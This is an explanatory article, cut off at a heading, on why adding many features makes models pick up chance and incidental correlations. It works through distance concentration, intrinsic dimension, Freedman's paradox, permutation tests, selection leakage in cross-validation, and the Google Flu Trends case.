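# High-dimensional features and spurious correlations: why more features can make learned models capture incidental patterns

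## Features, dimensions and the argument that more can be worse

In high-dimensional data, each example has many measurements, sometimes more than there are examples. A study of gene activity may have readings for 12,000 genes from 150 patients, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Statisticians have long argued that more measurements can make a model worse. With enough measurements, some will match the right answers in the training data for reasons unconnected to the task, and a model trained on those data can end up relying on them. How far the argument holds depends on what the extra measurements contain and how the model combines them.

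### Features, error and penalties

A feature is one measured or computed input to a model. A model that predicts house prices might use floor area, building age and distance to the nearest station. Each past sale is a training example, and its price is the label, the answer the model should produce. The number of training examples is n and the number of features is p, so a table of 500 sales with these three features has n = 500 and p = 3. Another name for p is the dimension of the data, because each sale is a point in a space with one axis per feature.

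Training error is the average size of a model's mistakes on the examples it learned from. Test error is the same average on examples held back from training. A model generalises when its test error is low, and it overfits when it matches the training examples closely but predicts new ones badly. For example, a model that prices each house by copying the price of the most similar house on record has zero training error, because the most similar record to any recorded house is that house itself. Its zero training error is therefore no evidence of how well it will price a new house.

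Held-back sales usually come from the same place and years as the training sales. Suppose both sets come from one city, and an agency then uses the model in villages. This difference between the training data and the data the model is used on is a distribution shift, and a model is robust to the shift if its error stays about as low as before. For instance, distance to the nearest station may matter a lot in the city but hardly at all in a village where everyone drives.

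The simplest way to combine features is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors on the training examples. Two common variants discourage overfitting by adding a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights (an L2 penalty), and the lasso adds λ times the sum of their absolute values (an L1 penalty), where the analyst chooses λ. Suppose two uncorrelated features, each scaled so that its squared values sum to one, would have weights of 2 and 0.3 without a penalty. With λ = 1, ridge halves both weights, to 1 and 0.15. The lasso subtracts 0.5 from each but stops at zero, which leaves 1.5 and 0, so the weaker feature drops out of the model.

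### The argument in four steps

The case against adding features is really a chain of four claims:

1. The space grows faster than the data. Each new feature multiplies the number of possible combinations of values, so a fixed number of points lies ever more thinly in it.
2. Among many features, some match the labels by chance or by circumstance.
3. Training cannot tell these features from meaningful ones, because both kinds lower the training error.
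4. The model relies on them, and fails on new data where the match no longer holds.

Accounts of the problem often skip the middle steps of the argument. Peng, Gui and Wu (2024), in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, write that sparse data lead models to overfit and weaken their generalisation. Their example is a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between two classes. With too few points, it can score well on the training samples but do badly on samples with different attributes. That is true, but sparse data only explain why a model has little to go on in most of the space, not why it would settle on a misleading feature in particular. To explain that, the argument also needs accidental matches and a training process that does not separate them from real patterns. The eight cases that follow test the steps separately,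 since a case can support one step and contradict another.

### How fast the space grows

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for the problems that arise as the number of dimensions grows. Peng and colleagues illustrate it with ten samples, dividing each feature's range into four intervals. With one feature, each interval holds an average of 2.5 samples. With two features, there are sixteen cells and the average falls to 0.625 samples per cell. With three it is 0.156, and with p features it is 10/4^p.

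More data postpones the problem only a little. The table below uses 1,000 points and ten bins per feature. Its last column gives the side length of a cube that captures 1% of the points when they are spread evenly over a space one unit wide along each dimension. With p features, the cube's volume is its side length raised to the power p, so the side length must be 0.01^(1/p).

| Features (p) | Cells | Average points per cell | Side of a cube holding 1% of the points |
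|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.0000001 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 10^100 | practically none | 0.95 |

With ten features, at most one cell in ten million contains a point. This sparsity matters for any method that predicts by averaging over similar examples. To gather 1% of the data around a house with ten features, the method has to include houses that span 63% of the range of each feature. To gather 10%, it has to include houses that span 80%. Such houses are not usefully similar. Using only the nearest example does not help either, because even that example tends to be far away. With 500 points spread evenly through a ten-dimensional ball, the median distance from the centre to the closest point is 0.52 of the radius.

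These figures matter most for methods that learn each region of the space from the examples in that region. A linear model instead assumes that an extra square metre adds the same amount to the price everywhere, so every sale in the table helps to estimate every weight. If that assumption is right and n is well above p, uncertainty about the weights adds roughly σ²p/n to the expected squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. For ten features and 1,000 examples, that is 1% of the noise variance. This added error grows linearly with p, while the number of cells grows exponentially. The growth in cells is a property of the space, and how much it increases a model's error depends on the assumptions built into the model. The formula breaks down as p approaches n. Well past that point, test error can even fall again, a pattern called double descent that is covered in the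 stock-return case.

### Distances that stop telling points apart

Thinly spread points also become almost equally distant from one another. A squared distance is a sum with one term per feature. For two random points in the unit cube, each term averages 1/6 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With p features, the sum averages p/6, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of p, because independent deviations partly cancel. At p = 100 the squared distance is about 16.7, give or take 2. At p = 10,000 it is about 1,667, give or take 20.

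In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the spread of the distances shrinks towards zero relative to their average as dimensions are added, the farthest data point ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. They also simulated the effect with a million data points and 1,000 query points. In one dimension, the farthest point was around ten million times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, that ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and in twenty, the farthest point was only four times as far away as the nearest. Correlation between features did not alone prevent the effect, since a dataset in which every feature correlated with every other behaved almost exactly like the one with independent features.

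Distances still separated near points from far ones in two kinds of data. In the first, the query falls inside a tight cluster, which stands out from the rest of the data even though its members are hard to rank by distance. In the second, Beyer and colleagues computed up to 100 features from two random numbers, and the distances kept the contrast of one- or two-dimensional data no matter how many features they added.

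The content of added features matters as much as their number. In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2014) simulated two classes of 100 points each, with 1,000 features. Only the first ten features differed between the classes, each by three standard deviations. They plotted the points along the data's two main directions of variation, using the first 2, 40, 200 or all 1,000 features. The classes were well separated with 2 features and with 40. With 200, the noise from the useless features outweighed the signal from the ten useful ones. Fan and colleagues call this noise accumulation.

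Distances between points explain the loss. The squared distance between two points is on average 10 × 3² = 90 larger if they come from different classes than if they come from the same class. With only the ten useful features, squared distances within a class vary by about 9 around their mean, so a gap of 90 is easy to see. With all 1,000 features, they vary by about 89, which is about as large as the gap. If all 1,000 features had differed between the classes by the same amount, the gap would have been 9,000, and the extra features would have made the task easier.

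Methods that rely on neighbours can still work when the signal-to-noise ratio is poor. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) separates the true part of each data point from the noise and examines when distances still reflect the true part. It concludes that the concentration of distances is the wrong test, because neighbour relations can still reflect the true part even when noise dominates the distances.

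### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent ways its data vary, which can be smaller than its number of features. Beyer and colleagues built a dataset with up to 100 features from two random numbers, so its intrinsic dimension was only two. Photographs are the standard example of data with a low intrinsic dimension for their number of features. Almost every setting of 150,528 pixel values looks like static. Recognisable pictures occupy a tiny, highly structured part of the space, where a turn of the head or a dimmer light changes thousands of pixels together.

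Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring data points. If data fill d directions, the number of points within a radius r grows like r^d, so in high dimensions the second-nearest point is barely farther away than the nearest. One common estimator uses those two distances, T1 and T2, and its estimate at a single point is 1/ln(T2/T1). A second neighbour 5% farther away than the first gives a dimension of about 20, and one twice as far away gives about 1.4. Averaging over many points makes the estimate less noisy. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a version with up to 20 neighbours in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and between 7 and 13 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset.

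They then tested whether the intrinsic dimension or the number of features, p, matters for learning. They used an image generator to produce pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, and controlled the intrinsic dimension by letting only 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's input numbers vary. Networks trained on pictures with a higher intrinsic dimension needed more examples to reach a given test error. The experimenters next held the intrinsic dimension at 128 and enlarged the pictures from 16 by 16 pixels to 256 by 256, which raised p from 768 to 196,608 but hardly changed the number of examples needed.

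The raw number of features can still matter, because adding noisy features can do damage even when adding the same number of redundant ones is harmless. Pope and colleagues enlarged their pictures by repeating pixels, so the new features were copies that added no variation. A feature that contains independent noise does add a direction in which the data vary. Pope and colleagues use this fact to raise a dataset's intrinsic dimension, adding random noise along a chosen number of directions. The useless features in the simulation by Fan and colleagues were also of this noisy kind.

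Theory suggests the same. In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the gap between a trained network's error on its training data and its error on the wider population. The main term shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the intrinsic dimension of the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each input. This rate doesn't depend on the length of those lists or the number of weights in the network. Halving the term takes 2^d times as many examples, which is about 1,000 times as many for d = 10 and a million for d = 20. Because the term shrinks so slowly, the formula is better for identifying what affects the gap than for predicting any network's error. The term is also multiplied by a measure of how strongly the rest of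 the network reacts to small changes in the embedding.

Published estimates of d for language models are far lower than the number of coordinates in the models' internal states. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values of about 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that d peaks at 19 to 22 in each of six models, or 1–3% of the coordinates.

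There is good reason to doubt these particular numbers. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the usual estimators give values that are too low, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension rises. They also point out that in nearly all networks, the true intrinsic dimension can never rise from one layer to the next, because each layer is a function that can stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such a function can flatten data into fewer directions but cannot create new ones. Yet almost all studies find estimates that rise through the early layers, and Schulte and Rügamer saw the same in three language models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The estimators are therefore not measuring intrinsic dimension in those layers, even up to a constant bias. The dog-picture experiment avoids this problem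 because its designers capped the intrinsic dimension by construction and did not need to estimate it.

### Chance and circumstance

The second step of the argument covers two different accidents, which Fan and colleagues compare to encounters in a big city. One is seeing two people who look alike but are not related, and the other is bumping into an acquaintance. Both become likely once the crowd is large enough, but only the second involves a real connection.

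The resemblance represents chance correlation, in which two variables that are unrelated in the population happen to correlate in the sample. In the housing table, the last digit of the listing number might track the price across 30 sales. Each such correlation shrinks as n grows, while the strongest correlation among many candidates grows with p. The searches through random variables measure how much it grows.

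Suppose a response Y depends on three features, so that Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + ε, where ε collects the unmeasured influences. An analyst who does not know which features matter gathers thousands in the hope of including the right three. Standard methods assume that none of them correlates with ε. This assumption becomes less likely to hold as the analyst adds features, and a feature that does correlate with ε will appear to help explain Y. Fan and colleagues call this problem incidental endogeneity.

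Fan and colleagues looked for this in data on 148 prostate cancer samples. They used the lasso to predict the activity of one gene, DDR1, from the activity of 12,718 others, and it kept 37 genes. They then refitted a plain linear model on those 37 and correlated its residual, the part of DDR1's activity it left unexplained, with every gene. To see what correlations chance alone would produce, they also shuffled the rows of the gene table, which keeps each gene's values but breaks any link with the residual. The real data gave many more large correlations than the shuffled data. This is solid evidence of links beyond chance, but weaker evidence of where the links come from, because a relevant gene that the lasso missed would produce the same pattern.

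Machine learning needs a slightly wider notion than endogeneity, that of an incidental correlation. This is a correlation that is real in the population the data came from, but is not part of the task and can break elsewhere. Suppose an estate agent's houses sell for more because her office is in an expensive district. Her name on the listing then predicts the price, and would still predict it after a million more sales in the same city. The prediction fails when she opens a branch in a cheaper district. Researchers call a feature like her name a spurious feature, and one that determines the label, such as floor area, a core feature.

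"Spurious correlation" is a confusing term because Fan and colleagues use it only for chance correlation, while it is used in much of the machine-learning literature for incidental correlation. The term can safely cover both if the reader remembers that the remedies differ. More data of the same kind fixes chance correlation, and an ordinary test set exposes it, because the listing numbers of held-back houses will not track their prices. Neither helps with incidental correlation. The agent's name predicts prices as well in the test set as in the training set, and only data from somewhere else will reveal the problem.

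### What training can tell apart

The distinction also determines how literally to take the third step, that training cannot separate misleading features from meaningful ones. If a core feature and a spurious feature both take the values +1 and −1, and both equal the label in every training example, a linear model has zero training error whenever its two weights add up to 1. It can put all the weight on the core feature, all of it on the spurious one, or divide it between them in any proportion.

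Penalties rank these solutions by the size of their weights. The ridge penalty is lowest for an even split, since 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 1² + 0². The lasso penalty is the same for all nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the spurious feature then reverses its sign in new data, the evenly split model computes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which gives no prediction. A model with all its weight on the core feature would be right every time, while one with all its weight on the spurious feature would always be wrong.

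If a feature matches the labels by chance, more examples will quickly break the match. A coin-flip feature agrees with ten labels about once in a thousand tries and with twenty labels about once in a million. If the match is incidental and as perfect as in this example, no amount of data from the same source will break it.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

The word "sparse" has three largely unrelated meanings in this subject. Data sparsity, as in the table of cells above, means that the points lie far apart because the space has many dimensions. A sparse feature is one that is zero or absent for most examples, such as a count of the word "conservatory" in house listings. Its opposite is a dense feature, such as floor area, which has an informative value for every house. A sparse model gives nonzero weight to only a few features, which may themselves be sparse or dense.

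Both sparse and dense features can be used in either sparse or dense models. Word counts from a few hundred listings are sparse features in a sparsely filled space. Fitting them with ridge normally produces a dense model, in which every word has some weight, while the lasso produces a sparse one by discarding most of the words. The gene readings in the DDR1 study are dense features, and the lasso built a sparse model from them by keeping 37 out of 12,718.

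Sparse models are the usual remedy for noise accumulation, because a model that leaves out useless features also leaves out their noise. They suit problems in which only a few features matter, and using a lasso does not guarantee that a problem is of this kind. The method must also select the right features. Fan and colleagues cite a proof that incidental endogeneity makes this selection inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data from the same source, the method may not select the features that belong in the model.

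## Searching thousands of unrelated variables for a match

The simplest way to test the argument is with random data. Suppose an analyst fills a table with random numbers, adds a column of random labels, and searches for the feature that best matches the labels. Every correlation in the table is due to chance, so the best match is always spurious.

### The best of many chance correlations

The correlation r between a feature and the labels ranges from −1 to 1, and r² is the share of the labels' variance explained by a straight-line fit on that feature. If the feature and labels are independent, r varies around zero across samples of n examples, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For 60 examples that is 0.13, so a correlation of 0.4 is about three standard deviations from zero. A correlation that large would be surprising in a single feature picked in advance, but it is ordinary for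 the best of several thousand unrelated features.

To see why, multiply r by √n. The result behaves roughly like a standard normal variable, and the probability that such a variable lies more than t from zero shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among p independent features, about p × e^(−t²/2) will therefore lie beyond t. That number falls to one when t² = 2 ln p, so the most extreme feature should sit near t = √(2 ln p). Dividing by √n turns this back into a correlation:

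largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

*Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression* (Fan, Guo and Hao, 2010) proves this for independent, normally distributed features when n and p both grow and ln p grows more slowly than √n.

With 60 examples, the formula gives a largest chance correlation of 0.47 for 800 features and 0.54 for 6,400. Eight times as many features add only 0.07 because the correlation grows with the square root of the logarithm of p. Keeping it near 0.1 with 6,400 features takes about 1,750 examples.

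The formula somewhat overestimates the largest correlation at these sizes, because the tail of the normal distribution is a little thinner than e^(−t²/2). The exact median is 0.42 for 800 features and 0.48 for 6,400. Fan, Han and Liu simulated both cases 1,000 times with 60 examples, and the whole distribution of the largest correlation was higher with more features.

The formula fails for very small samples. With ten examples and 800 features, it gives 1.16, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models* (Gong, Zhang and Liu, 2017) derives a version that holds for any n of three or more as p grows. Its main term is r² ≈ 1 − p^(−2/(n−2)), and a correction factor multiplies p^(−2/(n−2)). With the correction, the best of 800 noise features typically has a correlation of 0.88 across ten examples. As p grows with n fixed, the largest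 correlation approaches 1. These results apply to dense features, and rare yes-or-no features such as words require a different calculation.

A search over combinations of features finds much closer matches. In their simulations, Fan, Han and Liu also looked for the four features whose best weighted sum correlated most strongly with the target. With 60 examples and 6,400 features, the best single feature accounts for about 23% of the variance (0.48²). The unexplained part is again a column of random numbers, so the best remaining feature accounts for about 23% of it, and so on. After four steps, the unexplained share is 0.77⁴, or 35%, and the weighted sum's correlation with the target is about 0.8. An exhaustive search through all 70 trillion sets of four could raise that only to about 0.85. If the target were a gene that causes a disease, an analyst with these data could hardly distinguish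 it from a weighted sum of four genes unrelated to the disease.

Chance matches also make a model appear more certain than it is. Fan, Guo and Hao give the example Y = 2X1 + 0.3X2 + ε, where ε is random noise and thousands of other features are irrelevant. Suppose one of them, X9, has by chance a correlation of 0.5 with ε in the sample. A selection method may well pick X9 before X2, whose real effect is small. X9 then accounts for a quarter of the noise variance, which the analyst underestimates by that amount. Significance tests that depend on this estimate come out too favourable. In simulations with 50 examples and 1,000 features, the underestimate grew as the model included more irrelevant features. It was worse when the method chose each new feature to complement those already selected than when it took the features with the highest individual correlations.

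### Freedman's paradox

Analysts often use one regression to decide which features to keep and a second to test the ones they kept. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed that this can go badly wrong. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2010) describes how he generated a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns, using one column as the response and the other 50 as features. He fitted a linear model to all 50 features and kept those with a P-value below 25%. A P-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if no real relationship exists. He then fitted a second model to the remaining features, using the same 100 rows.

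Freedman ran this ten times. The blogger Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, ran it 1,000 times, with these averages:

| | All 50 features | Survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| R² (share of variance explained) | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F-statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| P-value of the whole model | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The F-statistic compares the variance explained per feature with the variance left over, and pure noise gives a value near 1. The first model therefore fits no better than expected from noise, even though it explains half the variance. Freedman proved that with p unrelated features and n examples, R² tends to p/n as p and n grow in proportion. The labels form a vector in n dimensions, and fitting the features captures the part of it that lies in a p-dimensional subspace. On average, this part has p/n of the vector's squared length, so 50 features and 100 examples give an average R² of 0.50.

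The second model is the misleading one. About a quarter of the 50 features, 12 or 13, should survive the first regression, and that many noise features picked in advance would explain about 12.5% of the variance. The survivors explain 31% because the first regression selected them for matching these particular labels. Their fit appears remarkable because the F-test is calculated as if they were the only features ever considered.

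In one run from OSE Data Science's lecture notes *Regression estimators of causal effects*, three features are significant at the 5% level in the first regression, about what 50 tests on noise should produce. The P-value for the whole model is 0.29. Nineteen features pass the 25% screen. In the second regression, six of them are significant at the 5% level, and the P-value for the whole model is 0.0006. Even the adjusted R², which compensates for the number of features, rises from 0.08 to 0.26.

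*Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) considers an analyst who reports a test only if a screening test is significant. In the extreme case where both are the same test on the same data, the second adds no information, because every reported result is significant. When there is no real effect, the false-positive rate among reported results is then 100%.

Lukacs and colleagues measured how feature selection affects confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. They used 40 examples, 20 noise features and stepwise selection, which adds and drops features one at a time according to their P-values. For the selected features, the intervals contained the true value of zero only 41.9% of the time. If the selection threshold were 5% instead of 15%, the intervals would never contain zero, because a feature would be selected only if its interval excluded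 zero.

Selection can also exaggerate weak real effects. Lukacs and colleagues simulated a feature with a true weight of 0.05, and its estimate averaged 0.168 when stepwise selection kept it. The feature seldom passed the screen unless chance had exaggerated its effect. Averaging over all possible models, with a weight of zero in models that omit the feature, gave 0.031 and restored the intervals for the noise features to roughly 95% coverage. This required fitting 1,048,576 models to each dataset of 20 features, so it is impractical for thousands of features without a shortlist.

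### Separating random labels

For classification, where the labels are categories, Thomas Cover counted in 1965 how many labellings of a set of points a linear rule can reproduce. A linear rule with an intercept adds a constant to a weighted sum of the features and assigns a class according to whether the total is above or below zero. If the points are in general position, such a rule can reproduce every possible labelling of up to p + 1 points. With two features, general position means that no three points lie on one line, and a straight line can then separate any three points by class, however they are labelled.

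The rule has p weights and one constant, so it has p + 1 numbers to adjust. Requiring the total to equal +1 for each point in one class and −1 for each point in the other gives one equation per point. With p + 1 points in general position, these equations have a solution whatever the labels.

With more points, only some labellings work. Cover's formula for the number of labellings of n points that a linear rule can reproduce is

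2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Four points in the plane have 16 labellings and the formula gives 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those that put opposite corners in the same class. Exactly half of all labellings work when n = 2(p + 1), and with many features the change around that point is abrupt. A rule with 1,000 features can always separate 1,001 points and has an even chance of separating 2,002 randomly labelled ones. At 2,200 points its chance is about one in 80,000.

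Combining features can produce a false fit with far fewer features than searching through them one at a time. Across 60 examples, the best single feature among 6,400 noise features reaches a correlation of about 0.48 with the labels, but a weighted sum of only 59 can match any labels perfectly, even coin flips. On new coin flips, the same rule will be right about half the time. When a linear model has at least n − 1 features for n training examples, a perfect training score therefore doesn't show whether the pattern is real.

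### Many small errors

Irrelevant features can do harm even if none of them correlates strongly with the labels, because many small estimation errors add up. Fan, Han and Liu showed this noise accumulation in plots of two simulated classes. Its effect on a classifier depends on how far apart the classes are.

A simple classifier averages the training examples in each class and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average. Let D² be the sum, over all features, of the squared gap between the class means, with each gap measured in that feature's standard deviations. With m training examples per class, each estimated gap has an error variance of 2/m, which adds up to 2p/m over p features. The classifier's error rate is about the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds D² / (2√(D² + 2p/m)). The table applies this formula to ten useful features and 100 examples per class.

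| Total features | Error if useful features differ by 3 standard deviations | Error if they differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0% | 6% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 46% |

The gaps in the original simulation are three standard deviations, wide enough that this classifier still performs well with all 1,000 features. With gaps of one standard deviation, the same 990 useless features triple its error rate. In both columns, the error rate approaches 50% as useless features are added. This agrees with earlier work cited by Fan, Han and Liu, in which standard rules that use every feature end up no better than guessing.

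Dropping the useless features would solve the problem of noise accumulation, but the analyst can find them only when the individual signals are stronger than the best chance matches. The estimated gap for a useless feature has a standard deviation of √(2/100) = 0.14, so by the formula for the best chance match, the largest among 100,000 should be about 0.14 × √(2 ln 100,000), or 0.68. A useful feature with a true gap of 1 will nearly always have a larger estimated gap than that, and keeping the ten largest gaps would recover most or all of the useful features. If the true gaps were 0.3, thousands of useless features would have larger estimated gaps than a typical useful one.

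### Measuring the chance level

Real features correlate with one another and rarely follow a normal distribution, so formulas for independent normal features give only a rough idea of how good the best match would be by chance. A permutation test estimates this directly from the data. The analyst shuffles the labels among the examples, which breaks any link between labels and features but preserves the relations among the features. The analyst then repeats the entire search and records the best match, using a new shuffle each time. If b of B shuffles give a best match at least as good as the one found with the real labels, the P-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

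Suppose the best of 6,400 features has a correlation of 0.5 with the labels of 60 examples. The usual test for a single correlation gives a P-value of about 0.00005, which would be right if the feature had been chosen before looking at the data. But this feature was chosen because its correlation was the strongest, so the test should account for all 6,400 features. If they are independent noise, at least one will have a correlation that strong in about 26% of random shuffles of the labels.

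The idea is old in fields that screen many predictors. Lanzante (1984), in *Strategies for assessing skill and significance of screening regression models*, reviewed significance tests based on random simulation for climate research. Gong and colleagues build a similar test into the selection process. At each step, their method adds the remaining feature with the strongest correlation only if that correlation is larger than chance would explain. They use permutations when the features have an arbitrary pattern of correlations.

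Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, extend the comparison to models with several features by deriving how well the best s of p features can match an unrelated response. For independent features, n times the best R² behaves like the sum of the s largest of p squared standard normal variables. For correlated features, they estimate the chance level by keeping the real feature table and repeatedly replacing the response with new random numbers.

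They applied this to gene activity in 90 people from Japan and China. The response was the activity of CHRNA6, a gene that researchers study in connection with nicotine addiction, and the features were 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. The lasso, with its penalty set by cross-validation, kept 25 of them, and the fitted values from a linear model refitted to those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the response. Chance alone can produce an even higher correlation. The table compares smaller and larger selections from the same data.

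| Features kept | Correlation with CHRNA6 | Median best match by chance | Level that chance exceeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.559 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.701 | 0.656 | 0.690 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 0.725 | 0.755 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.883 | 0.899 |
| 23 | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

Models with two or three features beat the chance level, but larger ones did not. Adding features improved the fit to the data, but the best fit achievable by chance improved faster.

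*Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (Fan and Zhou, 2015) adapted the method to yes-or-no outcomes. In data on 246 children with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, the lasso kept 40 of 10,707 genes as predictors of three-year survival without a relapse or similar event. This model's fit was not significantly better than chance. The largest model with a significantly better fit than chance had 17 genes.

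A lasso model can contain real signal and still fail this test, because the benchmark is the best match from a search of all possible feature sets, or a close approximation to it, whereas the lasso does not search for the best-fitting set. Fan, Shao and Zhou simulated data with four real effects among 400 features. With 100 examples, 40–70% of the fitted models failed to beat the chance level, depending on how strongly the features correlated. With 160 examples, 2.5–20% failed. The test is therefore better for identifying high correlations that could have arisen by chance than for deciding whether any real relationship exists.

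It can also limit the size of a model. In another simulation with four real effects, the cross-validated lasso kept 35 features. Stopping once the fit no longer beat chance left 15 features, including all four real ones.

### Selecting features before cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates test error by dividing the data into parts, for example ten, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part has been the test set once. The estimate is valid only if the test part has no influence on the model being tested. Analysts break this condition when they use all the data to choose features and then cross-validate only the final fit. Statisticians call this selection leakage, because information about the test labels leaks into the model through the choice of features.

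With the same 60 examples and 6,400 noise features, an analyst who adds the best remaining feature four times, using all 60 examples, gets a model that explains about 65% of the variance. If the analyst then cross-validates, refitting the four weights each time but keeping the same four features, the estimate drops only to about 58%. The analyst chose those features because they happened to match all 60 labels, including those in each test part, so they predict the test labels well. On new data, the model's squared error would be around 65% larger than that of a model that always predicts the average, because its predictions vary a lot and are unrelated to the labels.

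The remedy is to repeat the feature selection inside each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training examples. Different rounds will then often choose different noise features, none of which has any special relation to the test labels. To check the whole procedure, researchers can shuffle the labels and rerun it. If the cross-validated predictions are still good, information is leaking somewhere.

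Fan, Guo and Hao use the same principle to estimate noise variance. Their method splits the data into two halves, selects features on one half, and estimates the weights and the noise variance on the other. It then swaps the halves and averages the two variance estimates. A noise feature that matched the first half by luck is unlikely to match the second half too, so it does little to lower the noise estimate. In their simulations, this removed nearly all of the bias. The method still relies on the selection step to find all the features that matter using only half of the data.

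### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, a public system that used Google searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figure, which is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but usually about two weeks late. Google wanted to provide the same figure sooner.

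The engineers started with about 50 million search terms and 1,152 data points (128 weekly CDC figures for each of nine regions). They ranked the terms by how well each one on its own tracked the figures, then added the best ones together until the estimates stopped improving, at 45 terms. Some of the high-ranking terms had nothing to do with flu. Searches for high school basketball, for example, rise and fall with the American winter, as flu does. The engineers removed such terms by hand.

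Chance could have produced some strong matches among the system's 50 million candidates, but how strong depends on an effective sample size that nobody knows. Critics have often attributed the system's matches to chance because it had only 1,152 points to match. If those points were independent, however, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have a correlation of only about √(2 ln 50,000,000 / 1,152) = 0.18. They were far from independent, because the nine regions went through much the same epidemics and each week resembled the one before. If they carried as much information as 128 independent points, the formula would give 0.53. If they carried only as much as 20, the version by Gong and colleagues would give about 0.9.

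Basketball searches correlate with flu because both peak in winter. The correlation is incidental, but unlike a chance match, it would persist through any number of ordinary winters. The engineers tested the finished model on 42 later weeks per region, and its estimates correlated with the CDC figures at 0.97 on average. Pure chance matches would have failed that test, but a model that had partly learned to detect winter could pass it easily.

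In 2009, the system missed an outbreak of a new strain of H1N1 flu that spread outside the usual season, as one would expect if it depended partly on the time of year. Deleting terms such as basketball had evidently not been enough, because searches about coughs and colds are also seasonal and look relevant to flu. The engineers updated the model later that year.

A permutation test would be useful only if it preserved this structure. Shuffling individual weeks would destroy the smoothness of the data and make the chance level look far too low. Shuffling whole years, with each week kept in its place in the calendar, would be more informative. A basketball search would match the shuffled flu figures about as well as the real ones, which would show that it contained little information beyond the season. But the training data covered only about four flu seasons, which can be arranged in just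 24 orders.

The updated model failed differently, overestimating flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Its estimates were at times more than 50% too high in the 2011–2012 season and at times more than double the CDC figure in the next. Irrelevant terms that had matched by chance should have pushed the estimates up in some weeks and down in others, so the consistent overestimates suggest that the relation between searches and illness had changed.

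Google itself had changed its search service in ways that could lead healthy or mildly ill people to search for flu. In June 2011 it began to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Searches about flu treatments and how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the system's errors, which fits this explanation. Outsiders could not test it properly because Google never published the 45 terms.

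Alarming news coverage probably contributed to the overestimates in the winter of 2012–2013, when many people who were not ill may have searched for flu. It cannot explain all the overestimates, since they began more than a year earlier. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, an evaluation of the 2013–2014 season, also attributes the errors to leaving earlier CDC reports out of the model. Each week's errors helped predict the next week's, so comparing the estimates with the official figures as they arrived would have revealed much of the problem.

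During the period of the overestimates, a simple forecast based on earlier CDC reports and the time of year had an average error 36% smaller than that of Google Flu Trends. Combining the two made the error 52% smaller than that of Google Flu Trends alone, so the searches did add information that the CDC reports lacked.

Later models used that combination. ARGO, which Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and S. C. Kou published in 2015, uses the previous 52 weeks of CDC data and about 100 search terms. It applies an L1 penalty, as the lasso does, to discard terms that contribute little, and it re-estimates its weights every week from the most recent two years of data. The penalty limits chance matches, and the weekly updates let the model adjust when search behaviour changes. ARGO had smaller errors than Google Flu Trends, whose estimates Google stopped publishing in August 2015.

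## Experiments that add irrelevant inputs to tables and reward functions

Searches through random data show how easily a useless feature can match the labels, but they don't measure how much it harms a model that also has useful features. Researchers measure this by adding irrelevant inputs to a problem that a model can solve and seeing how much worse the model gets. The results range from almost no loss to complete failure.

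### Why rotation matters

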